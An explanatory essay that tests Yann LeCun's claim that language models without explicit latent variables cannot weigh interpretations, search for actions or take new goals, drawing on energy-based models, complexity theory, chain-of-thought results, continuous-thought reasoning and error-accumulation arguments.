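# Whether language models can reason and take on new goals without explicit latent variables

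## LeCun's claim and the concepts behind it

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Such models answer questions, write computer code and, when other software acts on their output, carry out tasks on a computer. Researchers disagree about how far this amounts to reasoning, and about whether a user can give a trained model a goal that nobody had in mind while training it. In June 2022 Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was then chief AI scientist at Meta, made an unusually specific argument against the models. He wrote that they lack abstract latent variables, meaning quantities that a system cannot observe and has to infer, and that without these they can neither weigh several interpretations of what they take in nor search for good actions. The argument takes up three sentences of his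 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), which mainly proposes a design for a different kind of machine.

### Tokens, transformers and hidden activations

A language model works on tokens, which are short strings of characters, often a whole word and often a fragment of one. Developers fix the vocabulary of tokens before training; it typically holds tens of thousands of entries or more. Given the tokens so far, an autoregressive language model computes, for every entry in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The surrounding program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product:

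P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its calculations, so that the network gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The weights normally stay fixed after that, so a user can change the model's input but not its weights. This raises the question of whether input alone can give the model a new goal.

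This kind of prediction suits words because there are finitely many of them. In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, the written version of LeCun's July 2022 lectures, Dawid and LeCun (2023) point out that a model can assign a probability to every word in a dictionary, but not to every possible next frame of a video or every possible sequence of a hundred words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of a hundred tokens. An autoregressive model avoids this problem for text because the product above gives each string a probability without listing them all, but video has no equally convenient dictionary.

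Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and further arithmetic transforms the result. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the top layer's vector at the last position. The vectors in between are called hidden activations. Training rather than a designer determines what information they carry, so researchers have to find out afterwards what it is. The activations depend only on the tokens so far, so the same text gives the same vectors.

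A language model uses the same number of layers for every question. Dawid and LeCun mention this fixed number of steps between input and output just before concluding that present systems cannot reason or plan. But a model that writes out intermediate steps does more computation, because each extra token requires another pass through the layers.

### The wording of the claim

LeCun's three sentences appear in section 8.3.1, "Scaling is not enough", where he answers people who expect human-level AI from ever larger language models. His first reason for doubting them is that tokens suit text, which is already a string of discrete symbols, much better than they suit continuous signals such as video. His second is that current models are "only capable of very limited forms of reasoning". He writes that the absence of abstract latent variables "precludes the exploration of multiple interpretations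 of a percept" (whatever the system takes in, such as a picture or a sentence) and the search for the best course of action towards a goal. He adds that "dynamically specifying a goal in such models is essentially impossible".

LeCun cites no experiment and offers no proof at this point, and he acknowledges in the prologue that the paper is not a technical or scholarly work in the usual sense. His wording is still strong: "precludes" and "essentially impossible" imply that a model can't do something, not just that it does it badly, so a single clear case of a model doing it would count against them. "Very limited" is a matter of degree, which makes it much harder to test.

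LeCun wrote five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and well before developers trained models to reason at length in writing before they answer. His claim was about "current models", but his reasoning also applies to most later ones, which are still autoregressive transformers without a designed latent variable. If that absence ruled out search in 2022, it rules it out now. LeCun held to his view after ChatGPT appeared. In the lecture notes of June 2023, he and Dawid wrote that large language models occasionally give an "illusion of reasoning" but have no understanding of reality.

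### Energy and explicit latent variables

The paper's definition of "latent variable" builds on the idea of energy. Let x be what the system has observed, such as a video clip, and y something it has not yet observed, or not observed with certainty, such as a proposed continuation. An energy-based model computes one number, the energy F(x, y), which is low when y is plausible given x and high when it is not. The model can therefore give low energy to many different y for the same x, which a network that must output a single picture cannot do. If the training data contain several continuations of similar clips, such a network learns to output something near their average, which Dawid and LeCun say is why its predictions are blurry.

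Often x alone does not settle which y will follow. LeCun gives the example of a car that approaches a fork in the road. The first photograph shows the car before the fork and the second shows it on one of the branches, and whether the two belong together depends on which way the driver turned. He represents the turn by a latent variable z, which he defines as "an input variable whose value is not observed but inferred". The model now computes an energy E(x, y, z) for each combination, and inference gets rid of z by taking the value that fits best:

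F(x, y) = min over z of E(x, y, z)

The Necker cube is a useful example. It is a line drawing of a wire cube in which two squares overlap, one at the lower left and one at the upper right. The drawing doesn't show which square is the front face, and most people see the cube flip between the two readings as they look. LeCun mentions the cube only in passing, so the details below are invented. Let x be the drawing, z the choice of which square is in front, and y a later view in which the cube has solid faces. The viewer should see the cube from above if the lower-left square is in front and from below if the upper-right square is.

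| Later view y | E if the lower-left square is in front | E if the upper-right square is in front | F(x, y) | Best reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid cube from above | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | lower-left in front |
| Solid cube from below | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | upper-right in front |
| A ball | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.1 | neither fits |

When the view from above arrives, the two values of z have energies 0.2 and 1.5, and taking the minimum, 0.2, selects one interpretation of the original drawing. Both cube views get the same low F because both, unlike the ball, are compatible with the drawing. Before a later view arrives, the model has no basis for selecting an interpretation, but it can explore both by setting z to each value in turn and predicting the view that would follow. LeCun thinks a language model has no mechanism for this.

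Taking the minimum throws away how close the contest was. The alternative is to add up the contributions of all values of z:

F(x, y) = −(1/β) log Σ exp(−β E(x, y, z))

The sum runs over z, and β sets how strongly the formula favours low energies. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives the posterior, which is the probability of each possible hidden cause given the evidence. For energies of 0.2 and 1.5 and β = 1, the lower-left reading gets about 79% and the other 21%. With β = 5, the split is 99.8% to 0.2%, and F is 0.1997, almost the minimum energy of 0.2. Dawid and LeCun observe that the full sum takes a lot of computation when z has many dimensions, so minimisation usually replaces it in practice.

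A latent variable may also be continuous. In the lecture notes, z is an angle around an ellipse with half-axes r₁ and r₂, and the energy of a point y is (y₁ − r₁ sin z)² + (y₂ − r₂ cos z)². If the half-axes are 2 and 1, the point (3, 0) has an energy of 10 at z = 0° and 1 at z = 90°. The second value is the minimum, and it equals the squared distance from the point to the ellipse. The notes also include latent variables closer to language, such as the parse tree of a sentence or the division of a stream of speech into phonemes. Like the cube, the sentence "I saw the man with the telescope" can be interpreted in two ways, because the same string of words has two parse trees.

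The amount of information z can carry must be limited. If z carries as much information as y, the network can ignore x and copy z to its output. Every y then gets zero energy for some z, so F no longer distinguishes one y from another. LeCun calls this collapse. He proposes preventing it by making z discrete, low-dimensional, sparse or noisy, so that it holds only what x cannot supply. If z has K possible values, at most K different outcomes can have zero energy, so z needs one bit for the cube.

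LeCun does not define "abstract" in the phrase "abstract latent variables". Presumably it refers to his preferred design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of y instead of y itself. One network encodes x, another encodes y, and a predictor uses z and the code for x to predict the code for y. The energy is the prediction error. The codes may leave out details such as the trees along the road and the texture of the pavement. z then only has to specify something like "left or right", rather than the colour of each pixel.

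### The proposed machine and what it leaves open

LeCun contrasts language models with a machine made of several modules. The perception module estimates the current state of the world. The world model predicts which state will follow from a given state and action. The cost module assigns each state a single number, called its energy, which represents the machine's discomfort. The actor proposes sequences of actions and, when the machine deliberates, revises them until the predicted cost is low. The configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand, and new goals enter the system through it.

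In this design, considering several interpretations and searching for actions are much the same process. LeCun states that there is "no conceptual difference between an action and a latent variable". The actor has to try out values of both, actions to find the best ones and latent variables because the state of the world is uncertain. This is why one missing component can seem to explain two different failings. If each latent variable has k possible values, there are k to the power t possible futures after t steps, or more than a million for two values and twenty steps. LeCun therefore calls for directed search and pruning, as in programs that play chess and Go.

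One detail of LeCun's design weakens the contrast he draws with language models. He suggests that the configurator could work by feeding extra input tokens to transformer modules, since this allows "the specification of a wide range of input-output functions". A user's prompt is also a set of extra input tokens to a transformer. The tokens in LeCun's machine, however, would set up a cost for the actor to minimise. In a plain language model, they change the probabilities of the next token, and no separate component measures how far the system is from the goal. Whether this difference determines what a system can do has to be tested.

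Because deliberate search is slow, LeCun also proposes training a second network on the good action sequences the machine has found, so that it can produce similar actions in a single pass. This is called amortised inference. He envisages doing the same for latent variables, with a module that learns which values are likely. So by his own account, a network can reproduce a good part of what a search would have found without searching when it runs. Language models could conceivably do this too, since they train on text by people who did a great deal of searching before they wrote. It remains unclear how well the results would carry over to unfamiliar problems.

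LeCun acknowledges gaps in his proposal in section 8.1. He notes that people seem able to cycle spontaneously through the interpretations of a Necker cube, and that different values of a latent variable could represent those interpretations in his machine. But the machine would need a mechanism to go through the values systematically, and he writes that "no such mechanism is described here". He also calls the configurator "the most mysterious" of the poorly understood parts, because it is supposed to break a complex task into subgoals and he does not specify how. These admissions do not answer his criticisms of language models, but they do mean that in 2022 he was comparing existing systems with a plan that had no finished answer to two of the three problems he held against them. Having a latent variable is evidently not enough for exploring its values, so his claim has to be that having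 one is necessary.

### Four claims in one

The passage runs together several assertions that could turn out differently, and evidence on one of them says little about the others.

1. Several readings. Can a language model keep more than one interpretation of an ambiguous input available, and use each of them? There are grades of this. A model might give some probability to continuations of both readings, or produce either reading on request, or move from one to the other unprompted, as people do with the cube.
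2. Search over actions. Can it find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal when the first plausible sequence fails? LeCun writes of "optimal" courses of action, which is a high bar, and one that people seldom clear either.
3. Run-time goals. Can someone give a trained model a goal that was not fixed in training, without retraining it, and does the model's behaviour then follow that goal? An output that merely mentions the goal would not be enough.
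4. Necessity. Does any of these abilities require an explicit latent variable?

LeCun's claim that a designed latent variable is necessary is easier to refute than to confirm. If a model without one clearly manages one of the abilities, the variable is not necessary for that ability. If the model fails, the claim is still not confirmed, because the cause could be too little training, the wrong data or a small network. An experiment in which a latent variable improves performance would not confirm the claim either, because it would show only that the variable is useful.

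### Three meanings of "latent variable"

Much of the disagreement over LeCun's claim is about what counts as a latent variable, so people who accept the same experimental results can still reach different conclusions.

LeCun describes the training of language models as yielding a "latent-free" generative model, and he treats the latent variable z as an input that some procedure sets while the model is in use. Dawid and LeCun add that the value of a latent variable "is determined outside the model". A latent variable in this sense is part of a model's design, so no experiment is needed to establish that a standard autoregressive transformer has none. The random choice of the next token does not qualify, because the chosen token becomes part of the text the model reads. The term "explicit latent variable" is best reserved for variables that are part of the design.

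A hidden activation might act as a latent variable even if nobody designed it to. Suppose that a model's activation along some direction is positive when the man has the telescope and negative when the speaker has it, and that flipping the sign changes how the model continues the story. Many people would say that the model has a latent variable for the sentence. Unlike an explicit latent variable, however, the activation is computed from the text, so the model can't ordinarily set it to one value, look at the consequences, and then try the other. The activation can carry information about both readings at once, perhaps with weights attached, which may or may not be as good as trying each in turn. To show that language models contain such activations, experiments must find the information there and also show that changing the activations changes the output.

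The remaining candidate is the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that some models write before their answer. Anyone can read it, so "latent" seems an odd word. But one can treat it mathematically as unobserved. If x is the question, y the answer and z the reasoning in between, then

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

with the sum over all the reasoning texts that the model might have written. Each sampled text is then one value of z. A program that samples twenty of them and keeps the best is searching over z in a straightforward sense, though over strings of words, and with whatever method it has for judging which is best.

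Whether LeCun is right depends on which of these things "latent variable" means. If only a designed variable counts, he is right that language models lack one, and the remaining question is whether reasoning and taking on new goals require one. A model that does both without one would refute him. If hidden activations count, a successful model may be using latent variables for the purpose he described, and his mistake would be to say that language models lack them. If a chain of thought counts as well, his claim applies only to models that answer without writing out their reasoning. His 2022 text favours the designed variable. A defender who adopts a wider meaning after a model has succeeded is defending a different claim.

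### What LeCun argues now

LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after twelve years. He founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs to build world models. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, puts the company's first funding round at a reported one billion dollars. As its executive chairman, LeCun now has a financial as well as a reputational stake in world models. His overall judgement of language models has not softened. At Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September 2026, he called them very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

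LeCun's argument for the claim has shifted. The fullest recent statement in his own words is *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with James Manyika of Google, where he lists three limitations of language models. First, nobody can predict every detail of the physical world, so a system must learn abstract representations and predict within those. Second, a language model has no world model to plan with. Third, developers train it on answers to the questions they can think of, but there are endless others. He does not mention latent variables by name, and even JEPA, as he describes it there, has only an encoder and a predictor.

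LeCun still makes the point about search, but with a qualification that was not there in 2022. He tells Manyika that "there's no search in a pure LLM", but grants that some systems, "no longer pure LLMs", do reason through search, with the language model generating many candidate sequences and a separate network rating them. He considers this very primitive and thinks that search belongs in a continuous space of abstract representations, not among tokens. But even a primitive search is a search, and this one works without a latent variable inside the language model, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier word "precludes". On goals, he now says that a world model lets one specify a target state and infer the steps towards it, whereas a language model needs training for every situation it may meet. This is close to the old claim, but without the words "essentially impossible". He does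 not mention ambiguous percepts.

LeCun mostly presents general audiences with the argument about sensory data, which was the other of his two reasons in 2022. The Vietnamese article *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* gives his figures. A typical large model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, or some 60 terabytes of text at three bytes a token. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about two megabytes a second through the eyes. The article puts the child's total at nearly 100 terabytes, though multiplying these figures gives 115. Raw bytes are a crude measure, because one moment of vision looks much like the next, while text repeats itself far less. The comparison is about what a system learns from and has no bearing on latent variables. Training a model on video would meet the objection even without latent variables, and adding them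 to a text model would not. LeCun's argument that errors accumulate as a model writes token after token also has no bearing on latent variables.

LeCun made a further concession in Seoul on 12 October 2026, according to *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal 凤凰网 that relayed a Korea Herald report. He said that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, where the sequences are predictable, but that most of the real world is much harder to predict than language. Many people would name mathematics first as an example of reasoning, so his remark is not easy to reconcile with the phrase "very limited forms of reasoning".

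## Theory: what next-token prediction can represent and compute

Mathematicians can sometimes check, without training a model, whether next-token prediction precludes a given ability. A proof might show that no autoregressive language model, however large, can weigh several interpretations or search among actions, or it might construct one that does. Existing theorems include results of both kinds. They count against LeCun's view of what next-token prediction can represent, but partly support his view of how much computation it needs.

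### Hidden causes without a latent variable

Suppose that something unobserved, z, influences how a text continues. It might be the intended meaning of an ambiguous word. The rules of probability then require that

P(next | past) = Σ P(z | past) × P(next | z, past)

with the sum over the possible values of z. The left side is what an autoregressive model outputs. On the right, P(z | past) is the posterior over the hidden causes. Statisticians call this kind of sum marginalisation, and z no longer appears in the result. So a model whose next-token probabilities are exactly right has to behave as if it held a posterior over the hidden causes, even if no designer gave it a variable for them.

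Take a story in which someone walks to "the bank". Suppose that the story so far makes this a place for money with probability 0.6 and the side of a river with probability 0.4. The next word is "fish", which has a probability of 0.01 in the money case and 0.2 in the river case (all these numbers are invented). Then

P(fish) = 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.086

P(river | fish) = 0.08 / 0.086 ≈ 0.93

A perfect model's next prediction depends on the 0.93 probability of the river meaning, even though the model never outputs that number. If "upstream" now has a probability of 0.05 under the river meaning and 0.001 under the money meaning, the model must give it 0.93 × 0.05 + 0.07 × 0.001, or about 0.047. The old weights of 0.4 and 0.6 would give about 0.021, an error that training would penalize, so nobody has to tell the model that "bank" has two meanings.

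A program with an explicit latent variable could write the same stories by first choosing a meaning ("river" four times in ten) and then writing to suit it. The autoregressive model starts without choosing a meaning, and the words it samples gradually settle one. Any given story has the same probability under both. The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) presents autoregressive modelling as an alternative to latent variables for capturing complicated distributions.

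Trying "river" and "money" in turn is still easier with an explicit variable. The nearest equivalent with a language model is to add a word to the text. The identity therefore establishes only the weakest form of the ability LeCun denied, which is giving some probability to continuations of both readings. It also applies only to perfect predictions. A model can ignore hidden causes that rarely affect the text and still predict almost as well, and experimenters have had to look inside trained transformers to find out which posteriors they represent.

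### Inferring the task from the prompt

The hidden cause can be the task itself. In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Xie, Liang and colleagues trace this ability to the coherence of training documents in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). A document tends to stick to its subject, so a model has to infer what the parts have in common to predict it well. The same inference works on a list of examples. Suppose a prompt contains three English words, each paired with its French translation. If each pair is ten times as likely under "translate into French" as under some rival task, the three pairs together multiply the odds of translation over that rival by a thousand.

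Xie and colleagues tested the idea on GINC, a small artificial dataset built to have this kind of coherence. Both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, learned in context after training on it, which suggests that the ability came more from the data than from the architecture. The small models also shared some oddities of large ones, such as being sensitive to the order of the examples and sometimes doing better with no examples than with a few.

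Real language models are at best approximately Bayesian. Before seeing new evidence, a Bayesian learner must expect its belief to stay the same on average. In the bank example, the river reading starts at 0.40. "Fish" has probability 0.086 and would raise it to 0.93, while other words would lower it to 0.35 on average. The weighted average, 0.086 × 0.93 + 0.914 × 0.35, is still 0.40. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites experiments in which language models violated a condition of this kind, the martingale property, on data whose order should not matter. The experimenters concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

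In this theory, a prompt can set a goal at run time by selecting a behaviour as training would have done, but without any further training. The theory has trouble with new tasks, because Bayesian inference can't settle on a task that had zero probability at the start. However, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes later work in which transformers imitated the Bayesian predictor even on classes of function they had not been trained on.

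### When the next symbol is too hard to compute

The identity gives the right prediction but doesn't account for how much computation it takes. The bank example has only two terms to add, but a text with a hundred hidden yes-or-no causes may have 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰. Lin, Jaech and colleagues proved in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (2021) that the calculation can require more computation than autoregressive models can perform. Their result is the strongest formal support for LeCun's position.

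Their proof uses strings that consist of a puzzle followed by a solution. The puzzle is a logical formula such as

(A₁ or not A₂ or A₃) and (A₁ or not A₄)

and the solution lists a value for each variable, 1 for true and 0 for false. The string 1101 solves this one. Checking a solution is quick, but every known method for deciding whether a formula has a solution at all can take exponentially long. This is the satisfiability problem.

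A perfect predictor must give 1 a probability above zero as the first symbol after a formula if some solution begins with 1, and zero otherwise. This probability can be used to test whether any formula F has a solution. If a new variable B comes first, the formula "not B, or F" always has a solution with B = 0, but has one with B = 1 only if F has a solution. The predictor therefore gives 1 a probability above zero right after "not B, or F" exactly when F has a solution.

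The theorem rests on the conjecture that NP is not contained in P/poly:

- P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³.
- NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem in NP.
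- P/poly resembles P, except that the computer also receives an advice string, of polynomial length, that depends only on n.

The advice represents a model's trained weights. It can contain the result of any amount of training on any data, so the theorem still applies however long the model is trained. If the conjecture is true, as most computer scientists believe, no autoregressive model with polynomially many weights and polynomial time per symbol can predict the puzzle strings correctly at all lengths. If such a model never outputs an exact zero, as is the case for nearly all language models, it will rank some invalid string at least as high as a valid one. For a related distribution, such a model cannot even approximate the nonzero probabilities to within a constant factor.

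Other kinds of model can represent these strings, but each gives something up. This is how Lin and colleagues compare them:

| Model | Compact? | Fast to score a given string? | Fast to generate a string? | Which sets of valid strings it can represent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | yes | yes | yes | some in P, but not all |
| Energy-based | yes | yes | no | all in P, but none that is NP-complete |
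| Autoregressive with latent variables | yes | no | yes | all in NP |
| Lookup table | no | yes | yes | any |

The latent-variable model produces the puzzle strings by working backwards. It first generates a solution in hidden symbols, then generates a formula that fits it, and finally copies out the solution. Each step is easy to compute. The hidden symbols have to come early because those at the end of a string add no power.

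So LeCun is right that latent variables can add expressive power. But the model in this example generates its own formulas. If someone else supplies the formula, the model has to find a solution, and if the same conjecture holds, no polynomial-time procedure can do that reliably, with or without a latent variable. LeCun's machine would have the same difficulty when searching for the z with the lowest energy.

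An ordinary autoregressive model generates the hidden symbols too, and they are latent only because the reader doesn't see them. Lin and colleagues describe "self-talk", in which a language model writes an intermediate analysis before its next visible word, in the same way. Their theorem therefore limits models that answer immediately, and a chain of thought is one way to avoid that limit. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) proposes another approach, a transformer that attends to sampled continuations before it predicts the next word.

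Lin and colleagues do not know whether the limit affects most problems in P or only specially constructed ones. The limit also applies only as lengths grow, so for any fixed length some finite model succeeds, though it might be enormous. In practice, the alternatives have gained little on ordinary text. In pilot experiments by Lin and colleagues, purely energy-based models predicted text worse than comparable autoregressive ones, while adding a learned energy correction to an autoregressive model improved predictions slightly on all three datasets.

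LeCun's demand for the "optimal" course of action runs into a related difficulty. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) points out that finding the most probable complete sequence can be hard even when each next-token probability is easy to compute. Choosing the most probable token at each step doesn't guarantee the most probable sequence.

### What written steps add

In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) repeats the objection about the fixed number of steps between input and output. This does limit a model that must answer in a single pass, and theorists have made the limit precise by comparing transformers with circuits of logic gates. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with polynomially many gates, including gates that output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. Essentially all known results place transformers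 without a chain of thought inside TC⁰, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

Suppose the task is to work out where each of five numbered cups ends up after a list of n swaps. This is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates have two inputs and whose depth grows like log n. Most theorists think that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰. If so, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the cup problem at every length in one pass. A transformer that writes down the new arrangement after each swap can solve it with only a small lookup per step.

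How far this goes depends on how much the model writes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out the following limits for an input of length n:

| Intermediate tokens | What some transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | only problems in L, which need working memory proportional to log n |
| About n | every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, such as the cups |
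| About n² | also whether a directed graph contains a route from one point to another |
| Any polynomial number | exactly the problems in P |

A logarithmic number of steps hardly helps, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem that it helps solve. The larger gains come from using the written tokens as memory. In the proof, the tokens record each step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and attention retrieves what the machine last wrote in the memory cell it is now reading. With no bound on the number of tokens, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine.

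Finding a route through a graph is a simple form of planning, and it is in P. An autoregressive transformer can therefore do this search in writing without an explicit latent variable, so "precludes" is too strong unless the chain of thought itself counts as such a variable. But the written search can be very long. For a graph with a thousand points, n² is a million tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal consider polynomially many passes through a large transformer likely to be intractable in practice. Their constructions use an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified normalisation step, although the upper limits hold without these.

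### Many paths in one vector

A model commits to one word each time it writes a token. In a design called Coconut (chain of continuous thought), the model skips that choice and feeds its final vector back as the next input. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proved that a two-layer transformer can use such vectors to follow every branch of a graph at once.

The prompt lists the graph's edges, a starting point and two candidate destinations, exactly one of which is reachable. Let Vc be the set of points reachable within c steps, and let uᵥ be the vector for point v. In the construction, the continuous thought after c steps is

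t(c) = (1/√|Vc|) Σ uᵥ

with the sum over all points in Vc. Take the edges A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E, E→F and G→D, with A as the start and F and G as the candidates.

| Step | Points in the thought | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1 |
| 1 | A, B, C | 0.58 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | 0.45 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E, F | 0.41 |

At the end, the model compares the thought with the two candidates. F has a weight of 0.41 and G has none, so the model answers F. A written search that started with A→B→D would have reached a dead end and had to go back.

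The first of the two layers copies the names of each edge's starting point and endpoint to the marker that ends the edge. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every edge whose starting point it already contains and adds those edges' endpoints. A further operation removes stray small weights and makes the rest equal.

About D continuous thoughts are enough, where D is the graph's diameter, the length of the longest shortest route between any two points. The best known method with written tokens needs on the order of n² tokens for a graph of n points. For a thousand points and a diameter of ten, that means about ten vectors against a million tokens. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether fewer tokens would be enough, so they have not proved that written reasoning is less efficient.

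The vectors in the proof also need more dimensions as the vocabulary grows, because each token gets its own direction at right angles to all the others. A thought is in effect a checklist of all the points, so it records that F is reachable but not the route, which a planner would also need.

Even so, the construction explores many alternatives without a variable that takes one value after another, whereas LeCun treats exploring alternatives and varying such a variable as the same thing. It can do this because the network computes a vector that contains all the alternatives.

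### Written against latent reasoning

Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, show that neither written nor latent reasoning is better at everything. Latent reasoning has the advantage when work can be done in parallel. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but only three rounds if four pairs are added at once, then two, then one. Written reasoning needs a number of steps proportional to the number of additions, while latent reasoning can finish in as many steps as there are rounds, provided that the model is large enough.

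Xu and Sato state this precisely using the classes TCᵏ, which contain the problems that circuits of depth (log n)ᵏ can solve. With (log n)ᵏ rounds, Coconut can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ. So can looped transformers, which pass all their vectors through the same layers repeatedly. A model that writes out (log n)ᵏ steps instead can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹. If the two classes differ, as theorists expect, this model can solve fewer problems than the other two.

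Small trained models showed a similar pattern. On arithmetic expressions, a looped transformer reached 99.4% accuracy with four rounds, while written reasoning reached 82.5% with 64 steps. On edit distance, which measures how much editing it takes to turn one string into another, written reasoning eventually did better, reaching 94.8% with 64 steps against the looped model's 90.7% with eight rounds. A round takes more computation than a written step because the looped model recomputes the whole sequence, so the numbers of rounds and steps are not a fair measure of total computation.

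Xu and Sato prove that written reasoning can approximate some counts, and sample from some distributions, that deterministic latent reasoning cannot. A language model that samples its written tokens can estimate how many solutions a problem has by making random trials and averaging the results, but the latent steps in their analysis involve no randomness. The proof assumes that randomness helps with approximate counting, which is unproven.

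LeCun writes in his slides that latent variables "can be sampled from a prior or swept through a set", so sampling is one of the things he wants them for. An ordinary chain of thought provides sampling, but a deterministic continuous thought doesn't. A latent reasoner that sampled its vectors would fall outside the theorem. People would still be unable to read its intermediate steps, which is another drawback that *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) mentions.

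### The argument from accumulating errors

LeCun's argument about accumulating errors is also mathematical. Let e be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e, the chance of error per token, is 1%, half of all answers have gone wrong after about 69 tokens. If e is 0.1%, this takes about 690 tokens. In 2024, LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* shows that by September 2025 the slide also included the words "assuming independence of errors".

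Besides independence, the formula assumes that the error rate is the same at every token and that the model never recovers from a mistake, as Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*. Suppose that a model goes off track with probability 1% per token and, once off, gets back on with probability 10% per token. In the long run it is on track 91% of the time, whereas the formula gives a 1,000-token answer about one chance in 23,000 of containing no errors. If a model notices and corrects a wrong turn in its chain of thought, the relevant measure is whether it ends up on track, rather than whether every token was correct.

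An external checker helps even if the model never detects its own mistakes. If each of 50 proof steps fails 10% of the time, the whole proof succeeds about once in 200 attempts. With up to four independent tries at each step and a checker that catches every error, it succeeds 99.5% of the time. Miranda proposes to compare the two error models on real systems of this kind but reports no results yet.

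Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute the constant error rate. They cite measurements in which only 5% to 10% of tokens really depend on distant context, while the rest become easier to predict as a text grows. If 50 tokens in a text of 1,000 depend on distant context and e is 1%, the chance of avoiding an error on all 50 is 61%. If the share of these tokens stays at 5%, that chance still shrinks exponentially with length, but twenty times more slowly. The exponential decay disappears only if their number grows more slowly than the text or stops growing, which Arbuzov and colleagues think happens in some tasks.

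When errors are not independent, one error can also make further errors more likely. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found this effect on long, repetitive tasks with a single right answer. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then fell to zero faster than LeCun's formula predicts. One possible cause is exposure bias, which arises because a model trains on correct text but has to continue its own text, including any mistakes, when it writes. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that errors do accumulate in this way.

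Errors do accumulate in some settings, but the formula (1 − e)ⁿ doesn't describe this well, and it gives no reason to call the problem unfixable. The problem also isn't specific to language models. LeCun's own design predicts many steps ahead by applying one world model repeatedly, and the formula would apply to those predictions too if their errors were independent and nothing corrected them.

### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

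If a proof shows that no model of a certain kind can solve a problem, the result also applies to trained models that meet its assumptions. But proving that some model can solve the problem doesn't show that training will produce that model. Merrill and Sabharwal constructed the weights for their proofs, as did Zhu and colleagues.

Zhu and colleagues then trained a two-layer Coconut model on graph problems with three or four steps. It solved almost all of them, compared with about 75% for a two-layer model with written reasoning, 83% for a twelve-layer one, and 50% for guessing. Its continuous thoughts resembled the vectors of reachable points more than those of unreachable ones, roughly as in the construction, even though the training data showed only the best path. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation. In a simplified two-layer transformer, how strongly the model follows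 individual edges stays bounded during training, which keeps it from committing to one branch too early. These results are encouraging, but they concern tiny models on the task the theorem was made for.

Written search can solve these problems in principle, given enough tokens and the right weights. Yet among the written-reasoning models in the same experiment, even the one with twelve layers got one in six wrong. These failures cannot show that written reasoning is incapable of the task. The theorem also cannot show that a commercial language model carries out a search when someone asks it for a plan.

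We also can't tell from a model's correct answers how it computed them. It may have used a shortcut that works on familiar inputs but fails on others. Even a lookup table with the right next-word probabilities for every possible text would satisfy the marginalisation identity, without comparing the two meanings of "bank".

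## Behavioural tests with ambiguous pictures and sentences

Experimenters have tested what trained models do with ambiguous inputs, because proofs about what next-token prediction can represent don't show this. The inputs include sentences with two meanings and pictures such as the duck-rabbit, a drawing of one head whose long projections can be seen as either a duck's beak or a rabbit's ears. The results are easy to misread because "handling ambiguity" can refer to any of four abilities.

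| Ability | Example with the duck-rabbit | Does LeCun's claim deny it? |
|---|---|---|
| Giving one reading | "A duck" | No |
| Listing both | "A duck facing left, or a rabbit facing right" | Yes |
| Switching when asked | "A duck", then "a rabbit" when someone asks what else it could be | Yes |
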